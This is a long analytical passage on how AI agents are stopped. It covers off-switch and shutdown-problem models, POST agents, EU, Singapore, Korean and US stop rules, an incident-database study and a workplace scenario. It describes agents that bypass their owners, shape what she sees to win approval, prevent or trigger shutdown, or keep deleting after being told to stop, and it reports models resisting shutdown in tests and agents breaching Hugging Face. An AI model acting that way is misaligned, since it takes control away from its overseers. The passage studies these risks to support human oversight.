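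However, uncertainty alone does not guarantee that an agent will defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why it might not: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the photograph agent could compare the image files itself, it might disable the switch, finish the comparison and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on who has access to which information and on how accurate the agent's confidence is.

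### An agent that controls what the owner sees

The agent partly controls the error rate e, since it often writes the question and chooses what to show beside it. To separate two kinds of mistake, let a be the probability that the owner refuses a good deletion, and b the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth 8 − 8a − 4b.

| What the agent shows | Likely response | a | b | Value of deferring |
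|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete 40 duplicates?" | she approves everything | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 40 long file paths and a warning | she often refuses, to be safe | 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| each photograph beside its supposed twin | she is nearly always right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.4 |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any numbers. If the owner approves everything, the agent gains nothing by bypassing her, because her approval produces the same result as acting without it. The prompts still appear, but they protect nothing. The agent has a reason to stop asking when she refuses too often. If she missed errors at the rate measured in the Sidekick experiment, about 42% with a plain chat window, but refused no good deletions, the value of deferring would fall only to 6.3.

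The third display raises the value of asking from 4 to 7.4 for an agent that shares the owner's interests. If the agent's score counts something else, such as the number of files it has cleared, a vague question scores best because the owner responds by approving everything. The off-switch game rules this out by assuming that the robot shares the human's interests.

### A rational person with part of the picture

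An agent may bypass a person even when they share the same interests and neither makes mistakes, if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example about deleting files.

The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

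| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, the files remain | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks but doesn't mention the type of code. On version 1.0, the average payoff from agreeing is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

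If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she gives the same answers as before and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well. The agent therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goals as she does.

This would change if the agent added one word to the prompt, "legacy" or "modern". She would then know everything relevant, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best arrangements. If the person can instead tell the agent everything she has observed, the agent never needs to defer.

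Between these extremes, extra information can reduce how often the agent asks. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the agent to ask every time, which is worth 1. If she sees the full number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running type A without asking and asking only about type B is worth 4/3. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she can agree on version 1.1 and refuse on 1.0. She could not infer this if the agent also asked about type A. Seeing the full number therefore improves her average result but leaves her in control of fewer decisions.

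Messages can have the same effect when the agent can't communicate everything it knows. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single additional message changes the agent's behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

Most people probably don't reason so carefully about why they are being asked. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate in advance usually think only one or two steps ahead. They therefore also study a person who ignores the fact that the agent chose to ask, and prove that better information can make the result worse for her. An invented table shows how:

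| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −9 |
| Version 1.1 | +5 | −3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +5 |

The agent runs type A without asking, since it always helps, and asks the user about type B. If she sees only the first digit of the version number and it is 1, she averages the four values in the top two rows, gets −1.5 and refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The average result is (1 + 5 + 3 + 5) / 6, or about 2.3. If she instead sees the full version number and it is 1.1, she averages 5 and −3, gets 1 and agrees. But the agent asks only about type B, which does harm on version 1.1, so the average result falls to about 1.8.

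An agent that controls the display would therefore calculate that it serves her better by hiding the second digit. Naming the code type in the prompt is a better remedy, because if she reads it, she gets the same 2.3 and nothing is hidden from her.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

The models so far assume that the agent is trying to benefit the person who holds the switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) drops that assumption. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

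The difficulty follows from ordinary expected values. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it continues and 4 if it is shut down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 30% chance that someone presses it. The agent could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Score if continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 4 | Score if continuing is worth 4 and shutdown 10 |
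|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Leave alone | 30% | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Press | 90% | 4.6 | 9.4 |

An agent that gives staying on a higher score than shutdown prevents the button from being pressed, and an agent that gives shutdown the higher score presses the button itself. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions. Most are standard requirements of consistent choice, for example that an agent which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The last condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button itself, only about what happens afterwards. Raising the score for shutdown helps only if the two scores match exactly, because any difference gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause the pressing.

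In the first case above, the agent would give up as much as 1.2 points to keep the button from being pressed. *The Shutdown Problem* shows that a more patient agent would give up more. An agent that counts only the next ten letters it files can lose at most ten by shutting down, while one that counts the next thousand can lose a thousand.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A request is evidence that continuing would do harm, which can reverse the agent's preference. In the photograph example, suppose the owner orders a stop 90% of the time when the deletion is bad and 10% of the time when it is good. After her order, the probability that the deletion is good falls from 80% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The deletion's expected value falls from 4 to about −10.8, so the agent prefers to stop.

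This works only if the agent's score depends on what is good for the owner. If an agent scores one point per deleted file, her order to stop gives it no reason to expect a lower score for continuing. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want without being so indifferent to them that it would continue into a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be right about catastrophes, which are his subject, but a much less indifferent agent could still delete its owner's inbox after she told it to stop.

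*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes changing what the agent has preferences about. Under its rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It prefers filing 60 letters in ten minutes to filing 40 letters in ten minutes. It has no preference between filing 60 letters in ten minutes and filing five in one minute, and adding more letters to the longer run doesn't create one. Since a shutdown shortens the run, the agent has no reason to give up anything to avoid it. It still tries to do well while it is running, however long the run lasts.

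Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way, including language models. Their reward function penalises an agent for choosing the same length again and again, so it learns to vary the length at random and to perform well at each one. They measure how evenly it does so with

Neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. In small grid worlds, where the agent collects coins and can press a button to change the length of the game, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores. In some simplified tests, leading AI models have resisted being shut down, according to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

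The main objection to POST is that it can make an agent less useful. Thorstad points out that a longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it. Suppose an agent can file 20 letters in a short session and 60 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long session and files 60. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and files 40 on average. The average loss, here 20 letters, grows without limit as the long session becomes more productive. Cullen and colleagues adopt a measure by which the neutral agent is still fully useful, because it files as many letters as possible for each session length. They accept that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

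Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful. This reply is fairly strong on a desktop, because the owner can decide how long the session lasts. If she wants all 60 letters filed, she can leave the agent running, and she probably doesn't want it to extend its own working time. The objection is stronger when nobody is present to decide, as with an agent that runs overnight and needs to restart itself after a fault.

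*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which the agent assists a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know, and adds the shutdown instruction to each of the agent's possible actions. The agent should then never find it worthwhile to block a shutdown instruction.

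### Conditions that a desktop does not meet

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one decision, and asking takes none of the owner's time or attention. Garber and colleagues report earlier work showing that the main results depend on the second assumption. If c is the value of the time and attention each question takes, deferring is worth 8 − 12e − c. With an error rate e of 10%, deferring is better than acting only if c is below 2.8. Approval fatigue would probably also raise e as the number of questions grows.

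In the game, the off switch works at once, but on a computer, a command the agent started can keep running after the agent accepts a stop, as happened with Joshi's test harness. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by treating the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, and it counts the shutdown as complete only when any helper agents have stopped too.

The models also assume that the signal comes from the right person. Orseau and Armstrong state that their agent should respond only to the signals its designers specify, and they leave it to those designers to make the signals hard to forge. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, and more deference would have made that agent easier to misuse.

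Desktop agents also don't calculate U, e or Δ before they decide whether to ask. Their questions come from training and from rules in the surrounding program, such as a prompt before each new app. A designer can use the formulas to see what a good rule would have to achieve, but not to predict what a particular product will do. Thorstad notes disagreement over whether artificial agents pursue goals in this calculating way at all.

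The agents in these models can all tamper with their switches, but an operating system can prevent an agent from doing so. An ordinary program on Windows can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Del, even if it would benefit from doing so. An agent's influence over what the owner sees is harder to remove, because the agent usually writes the summary of its own work. A list of changed files taken from the operating system's records would give the owner an account that the agent did not write.

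## Stop requirements in law and international guidance

The maker of a desktop agent decides what its stop control does and where the command goes, unless a law or a customer's contract sets a minimum. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets one of the most detailed legal minimums, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and most desktop agents are not.

### The stop button in Article 14

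Article 14, on human oversight, requires a high-risk system to be supplied to its deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies these five things to an agent that ranks job applicants, a use the Act lists as high-risk.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With an agent that ranks applicants |
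|---|---|
| understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | know that it reads scanned CVs badly, and notice when a whole batch scores zero |
| stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | remember that a ranked list tempts her to read only the top ten |
| interpret its output correctly | know what a score of 80 measures |
| decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | interview the applicant it ranked last |
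| intervene, or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | halt a run that is sending out rejections |

The stop must also halt the system "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify how a system reaches one. Suppose the agent has sent 30 of 80 rejections when the overseer finds that it misread the CVs. Halting at once is safest for the other 50 applicants. But if the agent is halfway through writing a record to the applicant database, it may be safer to let it finish.

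Machine safety has more exact terms for stopping. Perez cites IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it stays powered until it comes to a controlled stop, then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and stays powered. For an agent, these would correspond to killing the process, finishing the current record before ending the process, and pausing. A machine's emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and under a companion standard, ISO 13850, resetting the button must not restart the machine. An agent that relaunches itself after its owner kills it would not meet that last requirement.

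To check whether a particular stop is good enough, an assessor can use the general procedure in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The assessor analyses the risk, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, examines the measures taken and then makes an overall judgement. The catalogue treats human control and functional safety as separate areas, and sorts measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or its operation. For the hiring agent, a criterion might be that the agent sends no rejection within two seconds of the stop in any of 100 trials, including trials in which the model does not respond. Only a measure in the surrounding software could meet that criterion.

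The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply a way to stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer has no independent way to discover the risk.

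No public authority may operate a system's stop control itself. National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it, but the provider may have up to 15 working days to comply. These powers suit a defective product but are far too slow to stop an agent that is already sending rejections.

### Why most desktop agents fall outside

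A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. An agent sold for sorting files and filling in forms has no purpose on that list. The woman with the photographs is not even a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

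An employer that uses a general agent to rank applicants can bring it into the high-risk class. By changing the agent's intended purpose, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to provide a way to stop the agent. The original maker must then give the employer information and technical access, unless the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A firm that only subscribes to an agent can't rebuild its stop mechanism, so the duty can, as Perez observes, move to the party less able to stop the system.

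Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers therefore have no legal duty under Article 14 yet.

Delays in the technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Act presumes that a provider who follows an officially recognised European standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Until such a standard covers Article 14, each provider has to work out for itself what a safe state is. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, doesn't fill this gap. According to Perez, it mentions rollback plans and turning features off only as guidance.

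The Act also covers the general-purpose models that desktop agents use. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can take the model off the market, but they don't help an individual user whose agent is misbehaving.

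### The Singapore guidance

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus covers agents in general, including those outside the scope of Article 14. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten non-binding principles, drawing on practice at leading developers.

The interruptibility principle is more specific than Article 14. It puts the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, provides for graduated intervention as well as full shutdown, and makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing the agent's actions. Article 14 doesn't specify how a stop command must reach the system, so it doesn't expressly rule out a typed request like the one that failed to stop OpenClaw. It also doesn't assign responsibility for reversal.

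A separate principle on human oversight assigns responsibilities in advance. Developers build the means for an agent to pause and request a human decision, and deployers choose when it must do so. If an agent delegates to others, whoever runs the coordinating program remains responsible for overseeing the whole chain.

Bengio and colleagues cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. The photograph agent would need approval before its first permanent deletion, because that can't be undone. A rule based only on unusual behaviour might miss the deletion, since deleting files is the agent's job.

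Approval can also include editing the action. Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, can hand an action back to a person, who changes its details before it runs. If the agent proposes to delete 40 photographs, the owner can remove six from the list instead of rejecting all 40.

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, partly to counter approval fatigue. They also report that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent that proves reliable on small jobs can still fail on a large one, so it seems safer to relax the requirements separately for each kind of action and to keep them longest for irreversible actions.

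The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future work, including steps such as revoking credentials, ending helper agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence. Keeping a runaway agent stopped requires the same steps, so this gap is larger than it may appear.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korean law has provided for emergency shutdown since 2020. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization defines this as stopping the operation of "intelligent information technology" and the services it provides to others. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown from a developer, service provider or user to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to.

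The provision has two weaknesses. The science minister may publish minimum protective measures, including emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore request a shutdown from a company that never built a shutdown mechanism. Perez adds that the power is spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to use it, and doubts that it would work in a real emergency.

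Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The minister can order an operator to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Neither law would help someone whose agent is deleting email, because no life is in danger and an investigation takes far longer than the deletions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, but its government has used export controls to much the same effect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited. Any desktop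 agent that relied on one of these models would have lost access to it, perhaps in the middle of a task.

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

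According to Perez, the bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures of these kinds, and the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and would receive a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

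Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company offering such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

The incident that prompted the bill might not fall under it. The sponsors acted two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems offered to other parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

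Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, makes a broader objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to resolve an intrusion immediately, and he expects companies to settle for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is convincing for an attack that lasts minutes, but it is weaker against the duty to build a kill switch, because a company could use its own switch without waiting for an order.

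In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. If it didn't pass by then, it would lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Whether new stop laws are needed depends partly on why harmful systems keep running today. Perez investigated this using the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms that contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

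Both models read the same summary and up to eight reports for each incident, and answered three questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What stopped it, if anything?
3. If nothing did, was a stop available but unused, possible but missing, or impossible even in principle?

When a stop was missing, the coding also recorded whether technology or legal authority was lacking. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

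Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80%. Of the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered stops in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest match to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

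Perez judged that a stop was possible in all 972 cases where the system wasn't stopped. In 340 of them, someone could have used an existing stop and didn't. In the other 632, no stop was available, and Perez classed the gap as legal in 506 and technical in 126. In one example of a legal gap, some American courts used COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors. Switching it off would have been easy, but nobody had clear authority to order it.

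The pattern reverses for systems that act by themselves:

| Type of system | Incidents with a stop | Missing stops classed as legal | Missing stops classed as technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns an output only | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| assists a human decision | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| acts over several steps with little supervision | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The bottom row matters most for desktop agents, but only 6 of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Six is too few to show what desktop agents usually lack. Perez also found only two incidents in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped. A robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and a chatbot kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clearly the calculated avoidance that the mathematical models describe.

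### How far the figures can be trusted

The database collects things that went wrong. People are unlikely to report an agent that someone stopped before it did harm, so the true share of harmful runs that people stop is probably above 20%. Perez acknowledges this, and also that public harms such as faked videos are more likely to enter the database than less noticeable failures.

The coding is uncertain too. In 80% of cases the models agreed on what stopped the system, but because most answers were "nothing", random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 63% of the time. That figure follows from Perez's chance-corrected score of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in only 60% of cases. Perez settled disagreements by reviewing them himself or by applying rules fixed in advance, with a final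 rule that favoured the answer less helpful to his argument. He also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

The least robust finding is that missing stops are mostly a legal problem. A coding rule classified faked media and similar AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the law did not require anyone to remove it. Perez reports that removing the 78 cases decided by his own version of this rule would lower the legal share from 80% to 77%, and recoding them as technical would lower it to 68%.

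But the models had also applied the rule themselves, and it appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 257 of 632, or 41%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the headline result depends on how one classifies deepfakes. That choice affects the bottom row of the table much less, because faked videos are not agents.

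### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, both Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a law in Vietnam and one in California. Some are only loosely related to override. The Californian law, for example, requires a company that licenses its AI system to others to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the label identifying AI-made content.

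Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's is the clearest about who does what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, users must record and report the incident, and a state agency can demand a suspension.

None of the instruments in force covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply. None provides for a halt at several sites at once, although an agent stopped at one site may carry on at another. They also don't specify who may restart a system, or on what evidence. The published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain commitments to delay or withhold a dangerous model, but no procedure for stopping one already running.

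Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each site and an emergency power over infrastructure companies such as cloud providers. An order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period and state the conditions for resuming. Whoever receives a stop command would have to verify it.

### An interval before irreversible effects

Perez assumes that some stops will fail, so he also proposes limiting what an agent can make irreversible. For specified actions, the law would require a delay between the instruction and its final effect so that an authorised person could intervene. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a deleted file would remain recoverable, and a messaging service would delay sending a message. He would limit this requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting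 is dangerous.

Like the 30-second hold in the photograph example, the interval works only if someone checks before it ends. Deletions can have a much longer interval than messages, because keeping a file recoverable only takes up storage, while delaying a message may lose a sale. A law would therefore need different intervals for different actions, and Perez does not suggest lengths.

He would also keep essential records where the agent can't reach them. For a company, this means keeping offline copies and regularly testing that they can be restored. For an individual, he proposes a right to usable copies of critical medical and financial records in a separate store. A backup folder that the agent can open would not qualify, because the agent could delete it along with the original.

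### An agent on a work laptop

Suppose an employee of a European wholesaler runs an agent on her work laptop. The agent uses a model in another company's cloud. Its task is to update delivery dates in the wholesaler's shared database and email each customer the new date. The agent has misread a column, so every new date is wrong. When she notices after 20 minutes, it has changed 80 records and sent 80 emails.

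None of the stop requirements described here obliges anyone to give her a stop button. Changing delivery dates is not a high-risk use in the EU, and Korea's emergency power would not apply to it even in Korea. The American bill, if it became law, would require the developer of a large enough model to be able to cut off access to it, but only the developer or the government could use that switch. She has whatever control the agent's maker chose to build, though her employer can insist on more in the contract, such as a stop that works when the model does not respond.

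Several parties can each stop part of the system. The user can end the program on her laptop. The IT department can revoke the agent's access to the database and the mail server if its staff can still sign in, which is one reason companies keep emergency accounts. The model's provider can block the wholesaler's account, but a script already running on the laptop would continue.

It is safest to end the program and revoke its access together, then check the mail server's queue. The employee may hesitate to do this if her manager set up the process the agent belongs to. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems have the necessary authority, but nothing here assures her that she has it. The employer should therefore tell staff that anyone may stop an agent without asking first.

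The employer has to repair most of the damage. It controls the database, so under the Singapore guidance it would reverse the 80 changes. It should reverse them individually from a log, because restoring the whole database to its morning state would also erase colleagues' work. Neither the employer nor the agent's maker can delete the emails from customers' mailboxes, so someone has to send 80 corrections. If an email exposed one customer's personal data to another, European data protection law may also require the employer to notify the authorities within 72 hours. Whether the employer can recover its costs from the agent's maker depends mainly on their contract.

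A 15-minute hold on the agent's outgoing mail would have reduced the corrections from 80 to 20. By the time she noticed, only the emails written in the first five minutes would have been sent, and she could have cancelled the 60 still on hold. The hold would also delay every correct email by 15 minutes, which hardly matters for a delivery next week.

The duties change if she uses the same agent to rank job applicants after 2 December 2027:

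| Question | Updating delivery dates | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide the stop? | nobody, unless a contract requires it | the provider, which may now be her employer |
| Who may use it? | whoever the employer allows | the overseer the employer has to assign |
| Who must suspend use if there is a risk? | nobody under the AI Act | the employer |
| Who repairs the damage? | mostly the employer | mostly the employer; Article 14 does not assign this |
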